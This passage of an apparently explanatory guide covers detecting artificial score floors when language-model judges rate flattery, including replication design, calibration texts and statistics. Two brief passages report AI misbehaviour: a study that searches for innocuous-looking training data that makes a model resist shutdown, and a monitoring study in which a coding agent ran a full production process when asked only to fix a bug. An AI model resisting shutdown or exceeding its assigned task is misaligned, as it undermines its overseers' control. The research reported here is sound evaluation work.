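*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found a discrepancy of this kind. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code that is hard to read, and a language model can then tidy it up. A human and a model scorer rated 20 pairs of raw and tidied code and largely agreed on the order (a rank correlation of 0.77). But the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the model's ratings, almost entirely because the two rated the raw code differently. The study had only one human rater, so it can't establish whose ratings of the raw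 code were wrong. Texts with trusted ratings would help settle this. In the essay audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, 30 to 100 essays scored by humans were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove.

### A comparison model that nearly always wins

Pairwise comparison allows a reply to lose to the reference, so it has no floor at the baseline. It has one near a win rate of zero instead. Suppose a researcher compares the five conditions with a lavishly flattering model at level 9, perhaps because it gives the scorer a clear example of flattery. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates would be these:

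| | Strong encouragement | Mild encouragement | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against level 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Expected wins in 200 comparisons | 196 | 176 | 100 | 54 | 24 |
| Win rate against level 9 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Expected wins in 200 comparisons | 24 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a comparison model at level 9, 200 comparisons cannot separate the last three conditions, because almost half the time all three would win none. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the baseline from mild discouragement, a researcher would need about 11,000 comparisons per condition. With a comparison model at level 3, 66 per condition would be enough.

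Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of comparison model matters. They took 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing. Five scorers each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for about 866,000 comparisons in total. This let them rank the models using only the comparisons with one of the 22, and check that ranking against the one from all pairs.

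Models from the middle of the ranking made the best baselines, and those at either end made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as scorer, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B correlated with the full ranking at 0.957, while the one based on o3, the strongest model, correlated at 0.818. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts could not show how the other models differed.

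Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two get different verdicts against the comparison model. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the comparison model and 61% with o3 Mini, the best comparison model on this measure. They calculate that detecting a slight advantage, where one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, takes 617 informative prompts. With o3, that requires 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. In the flattery experiment, about 65 of 200 messages would separate mild from strong discouragement if the comparison model were at level 3. Probably none would if it were at level 9.

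The paper also concludes that the choice of comparison model matters about as much as the choice of scorer. Agreement with a human ranking varied by 0.18 between the five scorers, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between comparison models, depending on the scorer. Comparing these ranges is a little unfair, since 22 comparison models will usually produce a wider range than five scorers.

"Mediocre" here means mediocre among the models under test. A researcher studying a plateau mainly wants to separate the discouraged conditions, so the best comparison model would be close to level 1 or 2, not in the middle of all five conditions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues were able to identify the worst choices with a sample of 10 prompts.

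Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found a similar limit in human judgements. They used 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and ranked the models by their results against a single reference. They did this with ten references, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the site's full ranking. GPT-4 Preview, then one of the strongest models, gave the lowest correlation. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 Preview appeared in more votes than any other reference. But it gave a better ranking than the other references within the top quarter of models, the group it belonged to.

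The pattern was less clear when a model did the scoring. Xu, Gaur and colleagues repeated the analysis on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, with 20 references and 46 models. References from the weakest quarter of models were best at ranking models within each quarter, but had the lowest correlation overall. They conclude that there is no clear rule for choosing a reference. This is consistent with the arithmetic, which only rules out references so extreme that they win or lose nearly every comparison.

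Their results are more discouraging for small differences. The ranking from the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.87 with human rankings overall, but only 0.20 for models whose scores were within two points of each other. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the human ranking of such close models is uncertain too. Neighbouring conditions on a plateau may be just as close.

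### When results against one baseline don't predict the rest

In the Bradley-Terry model, each text has a single strength regardless of opponent, so changing the baseline alters the win rates but never the order of the texts. But scorers' preferences are sometimes non-transitive, meaning that they prefer A to B and B to C but C to A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as scorer, the verdicts formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly, and on 8% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as scorer, they formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions, mostly because of position bias. The win rates averaged over all instructions contained no cycles, but they weren't fully consistent. One GPT-4 model tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus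 68% of the time. The GPT-4 model should therefore have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72% of the time.

Small discrepancies like this can reorder a ranking. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 baselines. In one example from Xu, Ruis and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked above the other GPT-4 model with Llama 3 70B as the baseline, but below it with Claude 3 Opus. The lead in the first case was one percentage point, which could easily be chance, so the 20% figure probably reflects noise between close models as well as real non-transitivity.

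Equal win rates against the baseline therefore don't prove that two conditions at a suspected floor are equally flattering. The study's remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. After correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.950 to 0.964. But it takes little work in a small experiment, since five conditions form ten pairs. Allowing ties or asking the scorer to reason step by step made the verdicts less consistent, although the reasoning reduced position bias.

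### Why keep a baseline

A baseline removes differences between prompts. A user who shares a fine poem will get more praise than one who asks about a spreadsheet formula, under any instruction. If V is the variance of the scores and a share s of it lies between prompts, the difference between two conditions with n replies each has a variance of 2V/n when they use different prompts. With the same prompts in both conditions, the variance is

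2(1 − s)V/n

provided that a prompt raises the scores in both conditions equally. In Landesberg's data, where s was about 0.74, pairing would have given the same precision with roughly a quarter of the prompts.

The researcher can also have each reply scored alone, without showing the scorer the baseline, and subtract one score from the other. This keeps the benefit of pairing and avoids a one-sided question, but the scorer can't contrast the replies directly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested single responses without a reference and found that the preferred ones often scored above 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the rejected ones scored only slightly lower and many were tied. A useful compromise is to collect standalone scores for every condition and, separately, comparisons in which the scorer can rate a reply as better or worse than the baseline.

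Sometimes the baseline is also what the study is about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing everything with a natural baseline where one exists, but not using the results to draw conclusions about other pairs. In their example, a study of a new training method, the baseline is the newly trained model. For flattery, the unmodified model is the natural baseline for testing whether an instruction works, but whether a stricter instruction works better than a mild one is a question about another pair.

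### A threshold set on purpose

Researchers sometimes have good reason to ignore scores below a baseline. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless-looking training data that gives a model an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They trained a small model on each candidate data set, and a scorer rated how clearly its responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 1. Because the original model might sometimes show the behaviour too, they also measured its base rate. They estimated the uncertainty of that rate by bootstrapping, which means recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. A data set counted only if its average score exceeded the upper end of the base rate's 95% interval.

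The search used a cheap scorer, and optimising against one scorer can produce data that scores well because of that scorer's mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in the search, rescore the stored responses. They applied the threshold again and required at least three responses that showed the behaviour. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, because it allows for uncertainty in the base rate but not in the data set's own score. If both scores were equally uncertain, a data set with no effect would exceed the threshold about 8% of the time. Rescoring the same responses can correct a scorer's mistakes, but it can't correct for an unlucky sample. Ye and colleagues report that some of the side effects did not reappear when they trained the model again.

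Such a threshold differs from an artificial floor because scores below it are still recorded. Suppose the base rate is 0.30, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.36, and two data sets score 0.33 and 0.10. Neither counts as producing the behaviour, but readers can still see that the second seems to have reduced it. If the scorer had reported only how far each score exceeded the base rate, the two results would be 0.03 and 0, and readers could not see the apparent reduction.

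### Warning signs in the data

Several patterns suggest that the baseline, and not the texts, may have stopped the scores from falling:

| Pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Scores rise with encouragement but never fall below the baseline's | A one-sided question, or a baseline treated as normal |
| Fresh baseline replies average clearly above 0 for "how much more?" | A one-sided question with noisy scores |
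| Swapping the reply and the reference doesn't reverse the sign of the score | A baseline treated as normal |
| The largest fall is as large as the baseline's own score | Subtraction from a low baseline |
| Several conditions win almost no comparisons | A comparison model too far above them |
| Two scorers agree on order but have very different control averages | A raised floor in one of them |

A baseline that really contains no flattery would also produce the first and fourth patterns, so neither proves that the floor is artificial. The distribution of scores can also help. In the one-sided example, the share of replies that score 0 rises from 50% at the baseline to 84% under mild discouragement and 98% under strong discouragement. A continuing rise suggests that the texts are still changing, even where the averages look flat.

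Plotting each scorer's scores also shows how much of the scale that scorer uses. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* did this for solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the range from 1 to 10, while Qwen3-235B scored most of the same solutions near 10. If the baseline replies' scores are clustered at the end of the scale towards which the property is expected to move, a researcher can change the scale or the scorer before running the full experiment.

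## Designing a replication with independent scorers

The same suspicious pattern in the scores can have several causes. To find out why the scores stopped falling, a researcher can score the same texts again, changing one part of the measurement at a time.

### Freezing the texts

The researcher first saves every reply with the user's message, the condition, and the baseline reply that the original scorer saw beside it. Generating new replies would change the texts as well as the measurement, so a different result could come from either.

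New replies would also add noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether ways of making a model cheaper to run, such as storing its weights less precisely, make its answers worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 7. When it rated the same answer twice, the two ratings differed with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. When the unmodified model answered the same prompt twice, the ratings of its two answers differed with a standard deviation of 0.94. The scorer's own noise therefore made up only about 15% of that variance, and the rest came from the answers. (Kaplan gives 8%, apparently counting the noise of one rating, but a difference contains two.)

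The next step is to repeat the original measurement on the saved texts, with the same scorer and prompt. If the floor doesn't reappear, perhaps because the provider has updated the model, the old scores can't be combined with new ones. If the provider has withdrawn the original scorer, the researcher can still compare frames using other scorers, but can't tell whether the original was unusual.

### Crossing the scorer with the frame

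Suppose the original scorer could see the baseline and gave the last three conditions of the invented experiment 0, 0 and 0. A new scorer then rates each reply alone and gives them 3, 2 and 1. The floor is gone, but it could have come from the original scorer or from showing that scorer the baseline, because the replication changed both.

In a crossed design, each scorer rates the replies both alone and with the baseline in view, which separates the effect of the scorer from the effect of showing the baseline. If the original scorer's ratings start to fall once the baseline is out of view, showing the baseline produced the floor. If they stay flat while the new scorer's ratings fall, the original scorer produced it.

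Removing the baseline also changes the question, because scorers can't judge how much more flattering a reply is than a reference they can't see. An optional third frame can separate the two changes by keeping the baseline in view but using the scale from −10 to +10, which lets scorers rate a reply below the baseline. The user's message and the description of flattery should stay the same in every frame.

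Each scorer has to rate every condition. Kaplan had other models rate part of the material, and Claude Opus 5's ratings averaged 0.36 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5's. If one of them had rated the modified model and the other the unmodified one, their difference in severity alone would have produced a gap between the two models larger than 0.3 points, the smallest difference he had decided would matter in practice.

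Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested the effect of changing only the scorer. They gave 12 models the same favourable and adverse facts about a subject such as an insurance plan. Each model summarised the facts once neutrally and once with an aim such as increasing enrolment. Qwen3-8B then judged whether the wording of each sentence favoured the aim (1), was neutral (0) or worked against it (−1). Because Qwen3-8B was also one of the 12 models, they worried that it might favour its own family, so they had Llama-3.1-70B repeat all 5,129 of its judgements for two models.

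When the scorer changed, the aim still had a positive effect, but the estimate grew from 0.185 to 0.294 (59%) for Qwen3-8B's summaries and from 0.234 to 0.315 (35%) for Llama-3.1-8B's, even though the texts were the same. A second scorer can therefore confirm that an effect exists without confirming its size.

The increases for the two models differed by 0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.096. Giannouris and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that the new scorer treats one family differently. However, the upper end of the interval is half the size of the original effect for Qwen3-8B, so a sizeable family bias remains possible.

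### Calibration texts

If the scores are flat for every scorer in every frame, either the texts have stopped changing or none of these measurements can detect the change. Calibration texts can distinguish the two, but to test a floor they have to be less flattering than the replies on the plateau.

An editor can take replies from the plateau and delete compliments, or add a criticism that the reply had left out. Each edited reply is then less flattering than its original, even if the exact difference is unknown. It helps to make several versions of the same reply, with one, two and all of its compliments deleted, because a scorer may lower its score when five lavish compliments are deleted but not when only one is. Deleting a compliment also shortens the reply, so the researcher should delete neutral sentences of the same length from other copies and check that their scores don't fall.

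Sometimes the editor will find nothing to delete, which is evidence of a real floor but also means that no text can lie below the plateau. The researcher can then add one mild compliment to some of the replies and check whether their scores rise. If the scorer still gives them 0, its zeros don't show that flattery is absent.

Kaplan used a similar check, including two conditions he already knew were harmful, in which the model skipped its later layers to save time. Earlier measurements had put the losses at 0.59 and 1.05 points. The scorer detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but this time they measured 1.07 and 1.67 points. He attributes the difference to a change in how the model chose its words and to a new set of hard problems. The check shows that the scorer could detect a large loss on this material, but it is weaker evidence about losses near 0.3 points.

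Checks with texts that should score the same can't replace calibration texts, because a scorer that gave every answer the same rating would pass those checks.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a missing control can matter. Earlier studies had found that scorers often vote for their own answer even when it is wrong. But a scorer that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging other answers to it, and could vote for any wrong answer. The researchers replaced the scorer's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much more probability the scorer gave to its own answer than to the replacement.

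They did this for four published studies, using 37,448 questions, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's apparent preference for its own wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 30.6% to −5.1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference. The replacement answers matched the originals only in being wrong, so some of the remaining preference could exist because the original errors were more convincing.

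The same applies to floors. A score of 0 for replies written when flattery was strongly discouraged is hard to interpret until the researcher knows how the scorer rates replies with even less flattery.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, "falls" means that scores drop from the weakest condition on the plateau to the strongest, and "flat" means that they don't. In the invented experiment, these conditions are the baseline and strong discouragement.

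| Explanation | Original scorer, baseline in view | Original scorer, text alone | Independent scorers, baseline in view | Independent scorers, text alone | Calibration texts below the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real floor | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Score lower than the plateau when rated alone |
| Limit of the scale or rubric | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Score the same as the plateau |
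| Quirk of the original scorer | Flat | Flat | Falls | Falls | Score lower only with the independent scorers |
| Question with no answer below the baseline | Flat | Falls | Flat | Falls | Score lower only when rated alone |
| Original scorer treats the baseline as normal | Flat | Falls | Falls | Falls | Score the same only with the original scorer and the baseline in view |

A real floor and a limit of the scale predict the same results for the experimental replies, so a researcher needs the calibration texts to tell them apart. The last three explanations also predict the same results in the first and fourth columns, the only columns a researcher gets by changing scorer and frame together.

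All the predictions except those in the row on one-sided questions depend on the scorer being able to rate a reply below the baseline. If the original question was "how much more flattering?", scores given with the baseline in view will be flat whatever else is wrong, and a quirk of the original scorer will show up only when that scorer rates the replies alone. Causes can also combine. If scores fall only when independent scorers rate each text alone, the original scorer and the comparison with the baseline may each be producing a floor.

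Real results will be less tidy than "flat" and "falls", and a scorer may detect only part of a decline. Writing down such a table before scoring is still useful, because almost any pattern can seem to fit a favourite explanation afterwards.

### Blind ratings, fresh calls and repeats

The scorer should see nothing that reveals the condition. The researcher should remove file names, condition labels and earlier scores, since the experiments on blind and informed ratings found that such background can shift a score. Random identifiers can replace the labels. A few replies may themselves reveal the condition, for example by mentioning an instruction not to flatter. The researcher can't remove such a remark without changing the text, but can mark these replies beforehand and repeat the analysis without them.

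Information that the scorer needs should be the same in every condition. The scorer in JANUS had to know the aim to judge whether the wording favoured it. Giannouris and colleagues stated the aim for the neutral summaries too, so that its presence didn't reveal which summary the scorer was reading.

The researcher should score each text in a fresh call and shuffle the calls so that conditions, calibration texts and frames are mixed throughout the run. If the provider changes the model partway through, the change then affects every condition about equally. Recording the exact model version and the time of each call makes such a change easier to spot.

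Repeating a sample of the scoring calls shows how noisy the scorer is. Kaplan had 20% of the answers rated twice, and the two ratings were identical 86% of the time. With a scorer this consistent, rating every text many times would not be worth the money.

Suppose a replication uses 200 messages, with one reply from each of the five conditions and a second baseline reply to each message, plus 100 calibration texts, for a total of 1,300 texts. Scoring them all with the original scorer and two independent ones, each using two frames, would take 7,800 calls. Repeating a fifth of those calls would bring the total to 9,360.

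### Why two baseline samples

The plan includes a second baseline reply because a model answers the same prompt differently each time. If one baseline reply is unusually flattering, every modified model will look less flattering by comparison on that prompt. Kaplan therefore had the unmodified model answer each prompt twice and subtracted the average rating of those two replies from the rating of each modified model's reply.

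The benefit follows from the variances. If ratings of different answers to one prompt have a variance of σ², the difference between one modified answer and one baseline answer has a variance of

σ² + σ² = 2σ²

With the average of two baseline answers, the variance is

σ² + σ²/2 = 1.5σ²

Using two baseline answers per prompt instead of one gives the same precision with a quarter fewer prompts. Kaplan measured a standard deviation of 0.84 with two baselines, close to the 0.81 that the formula predicts from his 0.94 for comparisons between single answers. A third baseline answer would help much less, lowering the variance only from 1.5σ² to 1.33σ².

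A single baseline also makes errors correlated across conditions, because all conditions share the baseline answer, which contributes half of the variance in each difference. In a pilot with one baseline, the correlation between conditions was 0.49. With two baselines, the predicted correlation is 0.33 if all answers vary equally, but Kaplan measured 0.12. Some of his modified models varied much more than the baseline.

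The shared baseline doesn't affect a comparison between two other conditions. If m and s are the ratings for mild and strong discouragement and r is the baseline's, then

(m − r) − (s − r) = m − s

Extra baseline replies therefore help when the baseline is one end of the plateau, as in the invented experiment, but not if the plateau begins at mild discouragement.

The two baseline samples also provide a test with a known answer. Both come from the same model under the same settings, so their average ratings should be equal, however severe the scorer is. In Kaplan's study, the difference was −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). When scorers rate outputs with the baseline in view, one sample can serve as the reference and the other as the baseline condition.

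Kaplan also included a condition that used a method of speeding up the model which, in theory, leaves its output probabilities unchanged. During development, this condition exposed two software errors that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. In a study of flattery, the researcher could send extra baseline replies through the whole process under an invented condition name. If their results differed from the baseline by more than noise, that would point to a mistake such as mislabelled files.

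If the original study kept only one baseline reply per message, the researcher will have to generate the second set of baseline replies. This is the only exception to the rule against new replies, and it works only if the same version of the model is still available.

### Decisions to make before scoring

The researcher should choose the main contrast before seeing any new scores. For the invented experiment, it would be the drop in score from the baseline to strong discouragement when independent scorers rate each reply alone. An important second contrast is the difference between that drop and the drop measured when scorers can see the baseline.

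Average scores make a better main contrast than the share of replies on one side of a threshold. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their political stance to match a user's wording, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Three scorers rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the condition or which model had written them. Each scorer's ratings gave 20 effect estimates, one for each combination of ten models and two kinds of change to the question. All 60 estimates were positive and statistically significant, and they differed by an average of only 0.09 points from the estimates based on the median of the three ratings.

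Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often a change of terms moved an answer from one side of the midpoint to the other. For the seven open-weight models, this happened in 7.8% of pairs according to one scorer and 20.5% according to another. A one-point difference between scorers can decide whether a pair counts. Two answers rated 2 and 4 are on opposite sides of the midpoint, but they no longer are if another scorer gives the first answer a 3.

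The share of replies that score 0 has the same weakness. It can help describe a floor, but a slightly more lenient scorer could change it greatly.

All three scorers in the study were also among the ten models it tested, so they sometimes rated their own answers without being told. A replication should use scorers from different model families than the models that wrote the answers.

The researcher next chooses the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest drop that would matter in practice. Without it, they might mistake a statistically nonsignificant result for evidence of no change. Kaplan chose 0.3 points on the seven-point scale and counted a modified model as equivalent to the original only if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3.

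Such a rule is easier to state than to apply consistently. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits changed the average rating over all 220 prompts by +0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12), which is good evidence that little changed. For the 40 Chinese prompts, the change was −0.16 (−0.42 to +0.10). Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit model was indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in every domain, but by his own rule the Chinese result is undetermined.

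Calibration texts can translate this limit into an amount of flattery. If deleting one mild compliment lowers the score by 1 point, a limit of 0.5 corresponds to about one mild compliment in every two replies. The limit also determines how many prompts the study needs. With the standard deviation of 0.84 that Kaplan measured, an interval of ±0.11 requires 220 prompts and one of ±0.05 requires about 1,100.

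The researcher should also set the rules for exclusions first. A call without a readable score should count as missing, not as a 0, because counting failures as zeros could create a floor. The researcher can allow a fixed number of retries and report the failure rate for each condition. In the part of their study that described the user to the model, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues retried failed prompts up to five times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts in that part, and it failed more often when the user was described as a conservative. They left the model out of that analysis. A scorer that refused to rate the most flattering replies would similarly distort the averages.

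### Scorers that share errors

Scorers from different companies can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured this on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human ratings. It compared two specialised models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

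Where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Asking the ordinary models to reason longer, or using more expensive models from the same companies, didn't change the conclusion that the errors weren't independent.

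Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels, especially since Jev was so confident about them. Accurate scorers would all disagree with a wrong label in the same way. On all seven sets of texts with graded ratings, the scorers also agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared tendency to rate low could explain that too. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three ordinary models rated the texts lower on average than the human raters did. A tendency like this could give several scorers the same artificial floor.

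A second scorer may add little evidence if it tends to make the same errors as the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose flattery is falling and each scorer has a 30% chance of missing the decline. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If the second scorer repeats 90% of the first one's misses, both will miss it 27% of the time, and their agreement on a floor is hardly stronger evidence than the first scorer's result alone.

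Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found that models from the same family made especially similar errors. Sixteen models read 2,904 records of AI systems writing software and rated how serious a planted failure was, from 1 to 10. In one record, the system ran a full production process when it had only been asked to fix a bug and write tests. The reference rating was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

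The correlation between two models' errors was as high as 0.78 among the Claude models, and it was 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. If k scorers have equally variable errors and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. With ρ = 0.76, three scorers are worth about 1.2. With ρ = 0.3, they are worth about 1.9. The formula covers errors on particular texts but not a shared severity, which no amount of averaging removes.

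Apollo Research also found that averaging ratings from different companies' models improved accuracy more than averaging repeated ratings from one model, because the companies' models had partly different biases. But its reference ratings came from a series of language models, not from people. Staff reviewed 100 cases and agreed with 99 of them, but the study would not count an error that all the models and the reference shared. It is therefore better evidence that a scorer's model family matters than that scorers from different families are independent.

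Disagreement between scorers can be more informative than agreement. If one independent scorer passes the calibration checks and, without knowing the conditions, still rates strongly discouraged replies lower, the other scorers' zeros may mean only that they missed the difference.

### What a human sample adds

Human raters can help identify an error that all the models share. The sample can be small if it concentrates on the plateau. In the invented experiment, a strongly discouraged reply would be judged more flattering than a mildly discouraged one in 27% of comparisons. If people distinguished the two conditions equally well, about 35 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People will often be less consistent, so 100 pairs would be safer. The raters should not know the conditions or the models' scores, and at least two people should rate each pair to show how often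 they agree.

The details of a human check matter more than its overall agreement. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had members of the research team rate 200 answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the median of the three scorers, and 95.0% were within one point. But only 80.5% were on the same side of the midpoint, the threshold on which the scorers had also disagreed.

JANUS checked 100 of Qwen3-8B's judgements manually and found exact agreement in 79. Qwen3-8B gave a higher score to 10 of the 40 sentences that the human check labelled −1, but a lower score to only 3 of the 28 labelled 1. These rates don't describe the whole data set, because Giannouris and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of sentences with each Qwen3-8B score. Still, a similar table for flattery would show whether a scorer's errors are concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

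People can also check whether the scorer measures the intended property. Giannouris and colleagues took the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, and asked two people which summary in each pair gave a more favourable impression than the evidence supported. The two people picked the summary written with an aim in 56% of judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones. This supports using the scores as a broad measure of distortion, but it doesn't show that small differences in score are reliable, because differences are easier to find between extremes.

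An informal review is much weaker evidence. Kaplan looked over 32 rated answers and found no rating he would dispute. If he would dispute 9% of all the ratings, a random sample of 32 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. Someone who has already seen a rating may also find it easier to accept.

Human raters need the same calibration texts as the models. If people can't distinguish a reply from a copy with one compliment deleted, their failure to separate the conditions on the plateau is weak evidence against a difference that small.

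## Analysing the rescored data and reaching a verdict

Once the scorers have rated the saved replies both alone and with the baseline in view, the researcher can work out what caused the floor. The researcher should start with the distribution of scores, because an average doesn't show how many replies got the lowest score.

### The share of replies at the lowest score

Suppose the replication of the invented experiment covers 200 messages, with the original scorer and one independent scorer. The shares of replies that score 0 are these:

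| Scorer and frame | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text alone | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| Independent, text alone | 6% | 14% | 30% |
| Original, baseline in view | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent, baseline in view | 84% | 89% | 92% |

The original scorer gives every baseline reply a 0 when the baseline is in view, so its average can't fall however much the texts change. When it rates replies alone, 95% of the baseline replies score above 0, so the average can fall.

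The shares would also help if the standalone averages had stopped falling at a higher value, such as 4. If almost no reply scored 0, the bottom of the scale couldn't be the cause, and compression, the rubric or a real floor would be more likely. The main test still uses averages.

### From four falls to a verdict

| Scorer and frame | Baseline average | Strong discouragement average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
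| Original, text alone | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Independent, text alone | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Original, baseline in view | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Independent, baseline in view | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The frame effect is the fall with the text alone minus the fall with the baseline in view. It is 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0 for the original scorer and 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5 for the independent one, with a mean of 1.75.

To estimate the uncertainty in the mean frame effect, the researcher calculates the effect for each message and averages it over the two scorers. This gives 200 numbers with a mean of 1.75. A program then draws 200 messages at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their numbers. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. If the 200 numbers have a standard deviation of 2.4, the interval runs from about 1.42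 to 2.08.

The program has to draw whole messages because the scores for one message are related. If each scorer rated every reply four times, an analysis that treated all the ratings as independent could halve the width of the interval without any new messages. *LLM Judges as Raters* resampled whole essays for the same reason when it estimated the severity of its scorers. The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the choice of scorers, and two scorers are too few to estimate it. The researcher should therefore report 2.0 and 1.5 as well as their mean.

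The floor is an artefact of the comparison frame. When both scorers see each reply alone, they rate replies from the model strongly discouraged from flattery well below baseline replies, but when they also see the baseline, they rate them little or no lower. A quirk of the original scorer can't explain this, because that scorer also gives lower ratings when it doesn't see the baseline. This verdict assumes that the scorers passed the calibration checks, since otherwise the lower ratings could reflect shorter replies instead of less flattery.

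These four falls don't show whether the wording of the question or seeing the baseline produced the floor. Finding out would require the optional third frame, which uses a scale from −10 to +10.

### If none of the scores fall

Suppose all four falls are close to zero, and the baseline and strong discouragement both average 1.0 when the scorers rate each reply on its own. The verdict then depends on the calibration texts, for which an editor deleted the remaining compliments from 100 strongly discouraged replies.

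If the originals average 1.0 and the edited copies average 0.4, the scorers can tell when a reply contains less flattery than the originals. They would probably have noticed a similar drop between the conditions, so the floor is real. The model still flatters a little, and the stricter instruction doesn't change that. A decline smaller than the one produced by the editor's deletions could still have gone unnoticed.

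If the edited copies also average 1.0, the measurement has its own floor. Deleting the compliments didn't lower the score, so a stricter instruction could also have removed them without changing it. To find out whether the texts have stopped changing, the researcher needs a finer rubric, a better scorer or direct comparisons between the conditions.

### Why averages of bounded ratings can mislead

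The frame effect is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. The size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, depends on the scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained this with an invented memory experiment in which the probability of a correct answer fell faster over time in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the probability of a correct answer relates to the quality of the stored information, and that relation is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves for it. Forgetting was faster in that condition with two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions with the third, and slower in that condition with the fourth.

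Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km journey. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

The same can happen with flattery scores. Suppose an instruction lowers one model's average from 5.0 to 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and another's from 1.5 to 0.7. In points, the instruction works much better on the first model. But if the researcher divides each average by 10 and takes the log-odds, both models fall by 0.85. Conversely, falls from 5 to 4 and from 2 to 1 are equal in points, but the second is twice as large in log-odds. Neither scale is automatically right, because nobody knows how much flattery each point represents.

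The texts may be getting steadily worse even when their average scores fall by less and less near the bottom of the scale. Stretching the scale can reveal this decline, but it can't separate two conditions whose scores are identical.

Conclusions about order are safer. According to Loftus, a finding that one condition is higher than another survives any change of scale that preserves order. So does a crossover interaction, as when an instruction lowers flattery in one model and raises it in another. For average ratings, this holds if the whole distribution has moved in the same direction. In the invented experiment, both scorers rated the strongly discouraged replies lower when they saw them alone. The verdict depends mainly on that ordering and less on the exact value of 1.75.

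### Ordinal models

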